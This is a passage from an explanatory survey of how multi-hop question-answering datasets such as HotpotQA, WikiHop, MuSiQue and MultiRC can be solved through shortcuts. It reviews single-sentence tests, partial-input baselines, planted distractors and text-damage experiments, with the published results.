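where hᵢ is the vector for the sentence, q is the vector for the question and W is a table of weights that the program learns. Training raises the scores of sentences that contain the answer above those of the others. The stronger program is a version of BiDAF, a network built for SQuAD. It matches the individual words of the question and the sentence before it calculates a score.

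In one HotpotQA question, the reader is told that the Oberoi family is part of a hotel company and must name the city where the company has its head office. The intended reasoning uses one sentence to link the family to the Oberoi Group and another to link the group to Delhi. But the second sentence describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, which shares so many words with the question that a program can pick it without linking the family to the group.

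| Dataset | BiDAF version | Simple program | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.0% | 70.0% | 22.1% |
| WikiHop | 66.1% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| HotpotQA | 57.2% | 45.4% | 5.4% |

Both programs did best on SQuAD. This result is a useful check on the method because most SQuAD questions need only one sentence to answer.

Chen and Durrett presented these figures as a rough estimate. Picking the right sentence is usually easier than giving the answer, and some HotpotQA sentences contain several plausible answers, so a program needs the rest of the text to choose between them. WikiHop has a similar problem. In the Mumbai example, a program that picked the sentence about the Arabian Sea would count as correct because the sentence mentions India, although it also mentions three other candidates.

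### Answering without the passage

Chen and Durrett also trained a program that received only the question and the list of candidates, and it answered 59.7% of WikiHop's development questions correctly. Three published systems that read the text scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. Some questions can be answered from the candidates alone. One asks for the employer of someone named Navarro, and the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only candidate that could employ anyone. The program may also have learned which answers are common. Welbl and colleagues had found that always choosing the most frequent answer for each relation scored 38.8% on the test set, compared with 42.9% for BiDAF.

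Welbl and colleagues had also released a masked version of WikiHop, which hides what kind of thing each candidate is by replacing it with a placeholder, such as MASK7, that changes from question to question. Choosing the most frequent answer scored 12.0% on this version, about the same as guessing. Chen and Durrett's result applies only to the unmasked version.

To test whether the list of candidates was responsible, Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice dataset by combining each answer with nine names chosen at random from the paragraphs. The program that was not given the passage scored 68.0%, and a BiDAF-based program that was given the full text scored 70.0%. Adding more options lowered all the scores, but the gap between the programs stayed about the same.

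The 68% score means that a program trained on options may learn little from the text. Chen and Durrett acknowledged that random options are probably easier to eliminate than carefully chosen ones, so HotpotQA in its usual form may be harder to guess. When they trained the same kind of program to find spans and used the options only to narrow down its answers, it scored 76.0%. They therefore recommended span answers, and said that anyone using multiple choice should first test a program without the passage.

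### One paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues' single-hop program read a whole paragraph at a time instead of a sentence, and it had to produce the actual answer. For each of the ten paragraphs, the program proposed an answer and estimated the probability that the paragraph contained no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. This program scored 67 F1, eight points above Yang and colleagues' original one.

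They then examined 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? |
| Redundant information | 26% | Which American industrialist, known as the father of modern shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
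| One simple fact | 8% | When did Poison release the album *Shut Up, Make Love*? |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. In the Hefferline question, the distractors mention other universities, so a reader has to know which one employed Hefferline. In the Corliss Archer question, only one paragraph is about an actress with a government position, so a reader can ignore the film. Such questions might need two hops if the program had to search all of Wikipedia, which has many such actresses. The 34% of sampled questions with redundant information or one simple fact would need only one hop whatever the distractors were. Yang and colleagues had estimated only 6%, although their sample also included comparison questions.

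Comparison questions were harder for the single-hop program. On those that clearly need two facts, such as which of two writers was born first, it scored 54.5 F1, close to what it would get by guessing between the two.

The program still scored 52.1 when Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. Many of these fragments, such as "What government position was held", indicate little more than the type of answer.

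Better distractors did not remove the shortcuts. For each question, the researchers took 50 similar paragraphs from Wikipedia and kept the eight that the program thought most likely to contain an answer. Its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but rose to 60.1 after they retrained it on questions with distractors of this kind. It still read only one paragraph at a time, so it must have found other cues. When they supplied 500 distractors with the two needed paragraphs, the program still scored 53.1.

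### Planting a second answer

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote distractors to make the shortcut lead to two answers. One HotpotQA question asks what title the football statistics body IFFHS gave the father of Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. A reader is meant to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel and then find that he was World's Best Goalkeeper. But only one paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a reader can find the answer without knowing who the father is. Jiang and Bansal found shortcuts like this in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

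Their program copied the paragraph that contained the answer, then replaced the answer with a similar one, "World's Best Defender", and the article's title, usually the bridge entity, with the title of an unrelated article. The new paragraph matches the words "IFFHS" and "1992" as well as the original does, but it is not about Schmeichel's father. To keep programs from spotting planted paragraphs by their unfamiliar titles, the researchers also added the real article with each borrowed title. They checked 50 altered questions and found none in which the original answer had become wrong.

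A BiDAF-style program answered 42.3% of the original questions and 26.7% of the altered ones exactly right. Training it to find the supporting sentences as well raised its score on the altered questions to 34.0%. When Jiang and Bansal instead added altered questions to the training set, it scored 37.7% on the altered development set. With both changes it scored 44.7% on that set, slightly more than the program had first scored on the original questions.

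When a planted paragraph turned a right answer into a wrong one, the program's new answer included words from a planted paragraph 96.3% of the time. The program was evidently relying on cues that the planted and original paragraphs shared, at least on these questions. But planting paragraphs cannot make every question require two hops. For example, one question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as director, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* names both the director and the producers.

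### Taking away half of the evidence

Chen and Durrett's test and the single-paragraph program show that shortcuts exist, but not how often an ordinary program uses them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this for any program in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* DiRe stands for "disconnected reasoning", in which a program handles the pieces of evidence separately and never uses one to select or interpret another.

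One of their examples is a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph gives the year as 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. If the text mentions no other country's independence, the program can answer "India" without using the year.

For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the test makes two copies of the text, each with one of them missing. The program answers the question from both copies, and the test keeps the answer in which the program was more confident. If that answer is right, the program could have reached it without connecting the paragraphs. With n supporting paragraphs, there are

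2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

ways to divide them into two groups, and the test uses whichever division gives the program the best score. Each question's disconnected score is the lower of its scores on the original text and on the divided text, which prevents the program from gaining credit for questions it originally got wrong.

XLNet, a large language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues could attribute only 17.5 of those points to combining paragraphs, about the same as for a much simpler program. On a stricter measure, which also required identifying the supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the simpler program, but only three of those points came from combining paragraphs. The researchers also tested a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so could not combine them. As expected, its score was nearly the same when the evidence was divided.

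Trivedi and colleagues also converted HotpotQA into a harder task. Each question came with the complete text and with incomplete versions, and a program got no credit unless it identified every version that lacked necessary information. They trained XLNet on divided evidence to measure how well a program could score without connecting the evidence. It scored 59.8 on the original task and 40.7 on the new one, so programs could still earn many points this way, though fewer than before.

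### When a shortcut exists but a program may not take it

A question with a shortcut can still be answered by following the intended steps. For example, someone reading the passage about the Oberois may connect the family to the company before finding its head office. So even if a restricted program can answer a question, an unrestricted program may have answered it differently.

This objection applies to DiRe as well, because a program might reason when it has all the evidence and guess when it doesn't. People seem to do this. In Min and colleagues' human test, graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions, and others who lacked one of the needed paragraphs scored 82.1. Subtracting the scores, as DiRe does, would leave only about five points for combining paragraphs, although the students who had the full text may well have used both needed paragraphs.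 XLNet's 17.5 points are therefore closer to a minimum than a measurement of how much it reasoned. A program may also already know that the Cold War began in 1947, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged that DiRe would then count its reasoning as disconnected even if it had used the date correctly.

Jiang and Bansal's results are stronger evidence that programs took shortcuts, because their text still contained everything needed to answer correctly. A program that reliably identified Schmeichel's father should not have answered "Defender". But a program that could follow the chain and sometimes failed to might also have given that answer, so the drop doesn't show that the program never combined information.

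The objection is a better defense of the programs than of the datasets. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced DecompRC, which splits a question into simpler ones and uses the answer to one to complete the next. It scored 69.6 F1 on HotpotQA's test set, while the program that could read only one paragraph at a time scored 67.1 on the development set. DecompRC works in explicit steps and the other program can't, yet their scores are less than three points apart. Either method can correctly answer a question that has a shortcut, so a high score made up largely of such answers is little evidence of which method a program used.

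Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, made the intermediate steps visible with a program that first chooses a sequence of sentences and then answers from them. It reached 76.5% on WikiHop, the best score at the time. On HotpotQA, its sequences averaged 2.0 sentences, compared with 2.4 for those marked by people. The researchers attributed the difference to cases where the program could skip steps and go directly to the answer.

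### 2WikiMultiHopQA: rules for two hops

Later builders tried to remove the shortcuts in advance. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues generated 192,606 questions from Wikidata triples, Wikipedia summaries and handwritten templates for *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020). If a question goes from a film to its distributor and then to the distributor's founder, the film's article must mention the distributor but not the founder, and the distributor's article must mention the founder but not the film. These conditions exclude questions such as the one about *The Babadook*. The distractors cover the same types of things as the needed paragraphs, and the researchers dropped templates for comparison questions that could be answered from a single fact.

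They also used 28 logical rules to write questions that do not mention the intermediate step. One rule is

father(a, b) and father(b, c) ⇒ grandfather(a, c)

One example question is "Who was the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" The answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. The question doesn't mention his father, but a program might still guess the answer by counting back two earls.

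Each question comes with the triples that lead to its answer, so researchers can also test whether a program finds the intermediate facts. The automatic method left some errors. In a sample of 100 questions, eight relied on a fact that the Wikipedia text didn't support. In one triple, Rakel Dink is married to Hrant Dink, but the matching sentence states only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation.

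Ho and colleagues trained a single-hop program like Min and colleagues', and it scored 55.9 F1 on their dataset and 64.6 on HotpotQA. They took this to confirm that many questions needed several hops. However, they had already used a single-hop program to sort the questions. It averaged 86.7 F1 on the full set, and they put all the questions it solved, about 80% of the total, in the training set. The development and test sets contain only questions it had failed to solve, so a low single-hop score on them partly results from this selection.

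### MuSiQue: building questions from smaller ones

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) made multi-hop questions by joining single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD. They joined only questions that depended on one another, whereas the usual process was to write multi-hop questions first and look for shortcuts afterwards. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it can be joined with a question about who succeeded him to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

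A simple calculation explains why the dependence matters. Suppose a program answers each step correctly with probability p and a question has k steps. If the steps are independent, the program completes them all with probability

pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and four steps, pᵏ is about 0.66. If the program can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r = 0.7, it will do better by skipping them. Adding hops lowers pᵏ, which increases the shortcut's advantage. The researchers therefore wanted questions for which r was smaller than pᵏ.

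They used trained neural networks to enforce this. Let q₁ and q₂ be two single-hop questions, a₁ and a₂ their answers, and C the supplied paragraphs. A pair is acceptable if a strong program M fails in two situations:

M(q₁, no paragraphs) ≠ a₁

M(q₂ with a₁ removed, C) ≠ a₂

The first condition excludes questions that the program can answer from memory. The second excludes questions like one in HotpotQA that asks for the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so the program can find the novel without identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut. In practice, the researchers allowed a little overlap between the program's answer and the right one. Only 26.5% of the candidates for q₂ passed, so most of these single-hop questions were specific enough for the program to answer with the connecting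 name removed.

The researchers joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops. They added distractors until each question had 20 paragraphs, and kept the training questions, answers and paragraphs separate from those in the test sets. Seventeen crowdworkers then wrote each combination as a natural question. The dataset has 24,814 questions. A harder version pairs each question with a copy whose text lacks the answer to one of the steps, and a program has to recognise which copy it can't answer.

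The same workers scored 84.5 F1 on samples from HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue. The best program scored 79.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, close to the human score, and 49.8 on MuSiQue. A program that read only one paragraph scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on the older datasets.

The lower human score suggests that some of the difficulty comes from unclear questions. The filter might also have made MuSiQue hard only for the kind of network used in filtering, so Trivedi and colleagues tested an older kind, which scored only 13.6. But some shortcuts remain. When they repeated the filtering with programs trained on the finished dataset, 21% of the final steps failed. The filter also depended on the networks of 2021, and a model that has memorised more of Wikipedia could answer many of the separate steps without the text.

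### Recent uses

Researchers still test language models on all four datasets, often in ways that bring back old problems. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses the unmasked WikiHop, the version on which Chen and Durrett's program scored 59.7% without reading the text. *KGCaRe* (2026), which tests a method that builds a graph of facts from the text, uses 500 questions from HotpotQA's development set and describes the whole set as hard multi-hop questions. Yang and colleagues labeled a question "hard" if their 2018 program had not answered it confidently, which did not guarantee that the question needed two hops.

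MuSiQue records the steps needed to answer each question, which has made it useful for training as well as testing. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) generates training examples by having a model work through the steps of a question, then tests whether the model can answer new questions directly from the paragraphs. It reports results on all 2,417 answerable development questions, separately for two, three and four hops. The researchers also removed 22 training questions that matched a development question or one of its steps, so MuSiQue's training and development sets were not quite separate.

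Other researchers use the datasets to test search methods. *ConRAG* (2026) evaluates a method for finding chains of related facts on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent that breaks HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions into steps and searches for evidence for each step. For MuSiQue, the agent rejects answers longer than 15 words and names that already appear in the question, which suits the dataset's short answers. It also reads the number of hops from the question's ID. Someone asking the same question outside the dataset would not supply that number, so part of the agent's score may come from being tailored to the dataset.

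## Testing for single-sentence solutions when the answer is not in the text

Chen and Durrett's single-sentence test relies on the words of the answer at two points. During training, the program turns its sentence scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If pᵢ is the probability of sentence i, training maximizes

log(Σ pᵢ), summed over the sentences that contain the answer

During scoring, the program's pick counts as correct if it contains the answer.

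About 65% of MultiRC's correct options don't appear word for word in the paragraph. For these, the sum has no terms, so its logarithm is undefined and the program has nothing to learn from. Any sentence it picks also counts as wrong.

Even when the answer's words appear in the text, they may be in an unhelpful sentence. "Timothy" is a right answer to "Who is stalking Mary?", but the name occurs in the sentence that identifies the missing teacher, which doesn't mention stalking. The test would count a program as correct for picking that sentence and wrong for picking "He stalks Mary many ways".

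OpenBookQA has no paragraph to pick a sentence from, and its list of general science facts won't contain an answer such as "a steel spoon in a cafeteria". In WorldTree, a program could pick a sentence from the explanation, but the explanation's facts share words with the right answer by design, so matching words would often be enough to find that answer.

### Accepting whatever appears in the text

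A simpler rule would skip the sentence picking and accept any option that appears word for word in the paragraph. The averages that Khashabi and colleagues published show how it would do on MultiRC. A question has 5.44 options on average, of which 2.58 are right and 2.86 wrong. The paragraph contains 34.96% of the right ones and 25.84% of the wrong ones. For an average question:

- Right options accepted: 2.58 × 0.3496 = 0.90
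- Wrong options accepted: 2.86 × 0.2584 = 0.74
- Precision: 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.74) = 0.55
- Recall: 0.35
- F1a: 2 × 0.55 × 0.35 / (0.55 + 0.35) = 0.43, or 43 out of 100

A coin toss scores 47.6 on the test set, and accepting every option scores about 64 by the same averages. The rule accepts about 30% of the options, and it does better than accepting that share at random, which would score only about 37.

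The low score doesn't show that the questions need several sentences. One sentence of the paragraph is enough to answer the question about whether Christ seemed to leave the world, but the rule would still reject the option "yes" because that word is unlikely to be in the paragraph.

### Judging one sentence at a time

For MultiRC, annotators judged whether a single sentence was enough to answer each question, and people can recognize an answer in any wording. But the check must have needed roughly 70,000 judgements, given 9,872 questions, about 2.37 marked sentences per question and three judgements per question-sentence pair. Pairing each question with every sentence of its paragraph would have caught sentences that the question writers forgot to mark, but it would have needed more than 420,000 judgements. People also can't report cues that only a program would detect.

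An entailment program takes less work, and the maximum method already uses one to score each sentence separately. The result depends heavily on how well the program judges entailment. Trivedi and colleagues got an F1a of 66.8 on MultiRC's development set when they first trained the program on the sentence pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI, and 42.8 when they skipped that step. The same training raised accuracy on OpenBookQA's test set from 32.4% to 47.6%. A researcher using the weaker program would have concluded that single sentences answer far fewer of the same questions.

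An entailment program can also wrongly accept an option. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier on MultiNLI's hypotheses without the premises. It chose the correct label out of three 54.3% of the time, partly because words such as "not" and "never" tend to signal a contradiction. A program that has learned such cues might accept an option for its wording alone, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that a sentence supported it.

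Trivedi and colleagues also used software to replace pronouns in MultiRC's text when their referents were in other sentences. If the software identified "He" correctly in the film plot, "He stalks Mary many ways" would become a sentence about Timothy Emser, which answers the question by itself. Replacing pronouns this way is sensible for a question-answering program, but it brings information from other sentences into a test that is supposed to exclude it.

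The OpenBookQA test first required retrieving sentences from the book and from WordNet, five per search, so a low score could simply mean that the search had missed the right sentence.

### Damaging the text

Another approach is to damage the text and see whether a program can still answer. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) did this with 12 kinds of damage on ten datasets. Five, including SQuAD and HotpotQA, had span answers, and five, including MultiRC, MCTest and RACE, were multiple-choice. The researchers trained BERT-Large on the original training questions and tested it on damaged development questions.

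Each kind of damage to the text removes something that a reading skill depends on. The anonymized version replaces the words of the passage and question with codes such as "noun17", and a word keeps the same code throughout the passage. This is the only version for which the researchers also trained the program on damaged text.

For MultiRC, they measured the share of options that the program judged correctly and took 50% as the score for guessing. A better baseline is 57.2%, the score for rejecting every option. Accepting every option scores 59.9 F1a on the development set, which implies that 42.8% of the options are right. The last column of the table shows how much of the program's 20.8-point lead over the 57.2% baseline remained.

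| Text the program received | HotpotQA, F1 | MultiRC, accuracy | MultiRC, share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 63.6 | 78.0 | 100% |
| Question cut to its question word, such as "who" | 15.0 | 52.6 | None |
| Passage with function words only ("the", "of") | 7.8 | 61.9 | 23% |
| Passage with content words only | 56.2 | 74.5 | 83% |
| Words anonymized | 16.8 | 57.2 | None |
| Only the text most similar to the question | 16.9 | 67.9 | 51% |
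| All passage words shuffled | 23.6 | 64.3 | 34% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 43.1 | 71.4 | 68% |
| Sentence order shuffled | 53.7 | 75.6 | 88% |
| Numbers replaced at random | 60.0 | 76.2 | 91% |
| Logical words dropped ("not", "every") | 62.1 | 77.3 | 97% |
| Pronouns dropped | 63.4 | 77.4 | 97% |
| Causal words dropped ("because") | 63.3 | 77.6 | 98% |

Shuffling all the words of the passage lowered BERT's score by 17.6% on MultiRC and 62.9% on HotpotQA. The gap is partly due to the scoring, because a program that learned nothing would still get 57.2% on MultiRC but almost nothing on HotpotQA. On MultiRC, shuffling removed about two thirds of BERT's gain over that 57.2% baseline.

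The closest approximation to a single-sentence test keeps only the text that shares the most words with the question. BERT kept about half of its lead under this test. The remaining text averaged about 40 words, or roughly two sentences, so it may not always have been a single sentence. The development set also includes questions that had failed MultiRC's own check.

Removing the pronouns lowered BERT's score by only 0.6 points, although annotators had found that a large share of MultiRC questions required working out what words refer to. BERT may have matched names and other words instead, or it may already have been wrong on the questions that depended on pronouns.

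With anonymized words, BERT scored exactly the same as if it had rejected every option, and it had probably learned to do that. Sugawara and colleagues pointed out that when an option shares too few words with the passage, the codes that replace the words leave no way to connect the two. This makes MultiRC harder to solve by matching word patterns, but a person couldn't connect "noun31" to "noun8" either. BERT's low score on HotpotQA came largely from the distractors. Without them, it scored 56.4 on anonymized text and 76.3 on normal text.

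Across the ten datasets, BERT kept on average 89.2% of its score with content words only, 78.5% with words shuffled within sentences and 95.4% with the sentences in random order. The researchers concluded that most of the questions BERT could answer didn't necessarily require grammar or complex reasoning.

### What a failure leaves open

These tests can show that a question doesn't need a feature of the text, but they can't show that it does. Let f be a program, x a question with its text, y the right answer and σ the damage. If

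f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y

then it is possible to answer the question without whatever σ removed, and a single program is enough to show this. If f answers correctly only before the damage, another program might still manage it afterwards.

Sugawara and colleagues found that shuffling the words within each sentence cut BERT's score on HotpotQA from 63.6 to 43.1. When they also trained BERT on shuffled sentences, it scored 66.8, higher than the original model had on normal text, so the earlier drop may not show that the questions depended on word order. On MultiRC, training on fully shuffled passages raised the score from 64.3% to 70.1%.

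A program that guesses will judge about half of MultiRC's options correctly, so one correct judgement on damaged text proves little. A score well above the baseline across a whole dataset is stronger evidence, because it is very unlikely to be luck.

The researchers also compared BERT with people on 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly. With all the words in the passages shuffled, people could find a reason for the right answer in 30% of the questions, while BERT still got 75% right. The sample is small, but it suggests that programs can use cues that people don't see, which MultiRC's human check would miss.

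Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated tests of this kind on eight language models, using pairs of premises and hypotheses. When they removed the nouns, the seven models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance score on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool programs.

The models might have memorized MultiNLI during training, so the researchers made new pairs from recent Wikipedia text. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their score on new pairs in MultiNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on new pairs without its usual cues (37% to 57%). Memorization can't explain that difference. With the nouns included, the models correctly answered 93% to 98% of the pairs without those cues, so they could draw the inferences even though MultiNLI often didn't require them to.

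Damaging the text can also make a model favor one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of the normal MultiNLI pairs and to 87% of those without nouns. It kept 22% of its above-chance score by plain accuracy, and 49% after a correction for this preference. Without the correction, a researcher could mistake a tendency to reject damaged options for a loss of understanding.

A model may also do well on damaged text because it already knows the subject. On BioASQ, a set of yes/no biomedical questions, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance score when given no evidence. The science questions in OpenBookQA and WorldTree probably have the same weakness.

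### Removing one supporting sentence

Removing a supporting sentence damages the text in a more targeted way. This test works whether or not the answer's words are in the text, as long as someone has marked the supporting sentences, as MultiRC's question writers did.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this on datasets whose answers are mostly in the text. They removed one piece of marked evidence at a time from questions that three recent language models had answered correctly. The answer became wrong in 16.6% of cases on HotpotQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Accuracy over all the HotpotQA questions fell from 81.2% to 69.7%, but was 81.5% when the researchers removed a similar amount of irrelevant text instead.

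They then rebuilt MuSiQue questions to find out why so many answers stayed the same when evidence was removed. In a sample of 73 questions, removing evidence had changed 23.3% of the right answers. Rewriting the evidence with invented names raised this to 57.9%, which suggests that the models had remembered many of the answers. Adding complete chains of facts that led to wrong answers raised it to 91.3%. In one rebuilt question, a man's son and nephew have each written a manuscript, and each manuscript is in a museum, so a model can no longer answer by naming the only museum in the text.

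The results would be harder to interpret on MultiRC. A program should reject a right option if removing a sentence leaves that option without support, but a program that guessed would still accept it about half the time. Wrong options would usually stay wrong, so they would provide little information. The experiments that supplied facts for OpenBookQA questions were similar, and BERT-Large still answered most questions without the second fact.

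A large drop in score doesn't prove multi-hop reasoning either. In some questions in *CARAT* (2026), a test of language models on materials science, a model is supposed to follow a link to another site in a crystal and read the list of that site's neighbors. Removing the list lowered the score by 45.6 points, but removing the link lowered it by only 5.0. The text contained only one such list, so a model could have used it without following the link, and would fail without the list whether or not it followed the link.

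### Changing a sentence

A researcher can also change a sentence so that a different answer becomes right. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes a common method, in which a language model replaces the original answer with a new one throughout the passage and leaves the rest unchanged. This only works if the passage states the answer.

When an answer is inferred, the researcher has to change a fact it follows from. Changing Dirk Diggler's birth year from 1961 to 1957 makes him 22 instead of 18 when he meets Reed, and 22 is already one of the wrong options. Restoring the birth year and moving the meeting from 1979 to 1983 also makes him 22. A program that answers 18 for the original and 22 for both edited versions has very probably used both dates. This is better evidence of combining sentences than a drop in score, but few MultiRC questions are so easy to edit. For example, the answer to who is stalking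 Mary depends on a chain of events.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) edited whole passages. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles, prepared 12 questions for each and replaced the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the text consistent. If a passage reported 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. A language model drafted the questions, answers and rules, and people corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs. The annotation took about 200 hours.

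All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. It also fell, though less consistently, on questions whose answers were stated in the passage, so unfamiliar text seems to cause some difficulty even when little reasoning is needed. Replacing every name shows how much a model relies on memory, but a single sentence that answered the original question will still answer the renamed one.

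Editing only one fact creates a conflict between the passage and what a model already knows. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) scores such tests by counting answers that match the edited value as coming from the passage and answers that match the original value as coming from memory. Many wrong answers may match neither value. In Tighidet and colleagues' experiment, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these reasoning questions repeated the original answer, depending on the model. In the models they tested with a mix of real and invented details, accuracy fell until about half of the details were invented, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced.

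Science questions make the conflict worse, because editing a general fact usually makes it false. One test in *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests for language models, draws partly on science exam questions. It uses passages with false statements, such as that wood is magnetic, and checks whether the model answers according to the passage. If an OpenBookQA core fact were edited in a similar way, the model would have to accept the false fact and also use its own knowledge for the second fact, such as which of the options is made of wood. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studies this combination with premises such as Paris being in Italy, and says language models struggle with it.

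A model can also appear to accept a false premise when it is only reacting to a word. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tests models with the premise that cats are vegetarians. A model might then prefer "cabbages" as cat food simply because "vegetarians" is nearby. To check for this, the researchers kept the premise but made the next sentence about the real world, so the ordinary answer should be preferred again. Most models changed their preference only slightly, although GPT-3 was somewhat more sensitive. An edited OpenBookQA question would need the same control, since the word "wood" next to "magnetic" might be enough to make a model choose a wooden object.

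## Choosing the right option without the question or the passage

A partial-input baseline is a program that never receives part of the input, such as the whole passage or the question. If it still does better than guessing, the part it did receive must contain clues to the answer. In a multiple-choice test, that part usually includes the options, which may contain clues because whoever wrote them knew which one was right.

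### Why inferred answers come with options

People can word an inferred answer in many ways. If someone answered "Who is stalking Mary?" with "the kindergarten teacher", a program that compares strings couldn't tell that this is Timothy, so Khashabi and colleagues gave MultiRC's questions written answer options.

Some answer options can be ruled out without reading the passage. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) gives the example "Mina's sister's name is", with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Ruling out David raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. The paper also reports that programs answered some questions accurately and confidently without the passage, partly because of weak distractors like David.

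The position of the right answer can also reveal it. Before Mihaylov and colleagues shuffled OpenBookQA's options, a program could have scored about 69% by always choosing the first. Their rule on option length removed the largest differences in length, but smaller ones remained. The right answer is the longest option in 18.6% of the questions and the shortest in 3.6%, so a program that avoided the shortest option would rarely rule out the right answer. Both figures are below 25%, probably because short options often tie for length.

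### Three programs that had no facts

Mihaylov and colleagues also trained three small neural networks to test how much the options revealed about the right answer. Each network first turns the words of an option into a vector.

The plausible answer detector takes only the options as input. It scores each one separately and picks the highest, so it can learn only which phrases sound like answers to science questions, and "flying cats" and "a magical place" don't. Such options would sometimes be right if the questions could ask which of four things is *not* true, but the builders had excluded negative words as a safeguard, which made silliness a more reliable sign that an option is wrong.

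The odd-one-out solver compares the options with one another. For two options with vectors u and v, it calculates

Att(u, v) = Wᵀ[u; v; u·v; |u − v|]

The brackets join the two vectors, their number-by-number products and the sizes of their differences into one list. W is a list of learned weights. The solver adds up each option's three comparison scores and picks the option with the lowest total, the one least like the rest. Mihaylov and colleagues expected this to work because workers usually start with the right answer and then invent three wrong ones, which tend to have something in common.

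The third program, question match, applies the same formula to the question and each option, then picks the option that fits best. It uses no science facts beyond what it learned in training.

| Program | What it receives | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Plausible answer detector | Options, one at a time | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| Odd-one-out solver | Options, compared with one another | 56.9% | 50.2% |
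| Question match | Question and options | 54.6% | 50.2% |

The researchers trained each program five times, and the test scores varied by about a point between runs, so the three programs scored about the same and giving a program the question made no measurable difference. The networks that were given no facts also tended to answer the same questions correctly. All of them were right on 34.4% of the development set, compared with at most 17% if their successes had been unrelated.

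Mihaylov and colleagues concluded that dataset builders should run such tests early, although they kept the questions that their own programs had solved.

Question match did much worse on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions taken from real exams. Its score of 33.9% was the best result on ARC's harder questions at the time. The two datasets differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that professional exam writers are better than crowdworkers at writing wrong answers.

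### MultiRC without its paragraph

Picking the odd one out doesn't work on MultiRC because any number of options may be right. All of Khashabi and colleagues' baselines except random guessing had access to the paragraph. Sugawara and colleagues later tested BERT-Large on the development set with the passage removed, with the question removed, and with both removed.

| What BERT received | Options judged correctly |
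|---|---|
| Passage, question and option | 78.0% |
| Question and option | 61.7% |
| Passage and option | 53.2% |
| Option only | 57.2% |

The researchers took scores above 50% as a sign of bias in the options. But when BERT was given only the answer option, it scored the same as it would have by rejecting every option, which is probably what it did. When it was also given the question, it scored 4.5 points higher, about a fifth of its gain over that baseline when it had the passage too.

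Given the passage but not the question, BERT did worse than if it had rejected every option. It may have accepted options that the passage mentions, a poor strategy when the question writers deliberately used other people and things from the passage as wrong options. On MCTest's children's stories, where guessing gives 25%, BERT picked the right option 61.6% of the time without the question.

By this test, MultiRC's options give away much less than OpenBookQA's. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Mihaylov and colleagues trained their programs on the options, while BERT had never trained without a passage. Sugawara and colleagues measured the effect of such training on SWAG, a test of choosing what happens next after a given sentence. Without that sentence, BERT scored 71.7% when trained on complete questions and 74.9% when trained without the sentence. Its 61.7% on MultiRC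 is therefore a minimum for what it could score without the passage. Chen and Durrett trained their program without the passages, and it matched some full systems on WikiHop.

### Language models that see only the options

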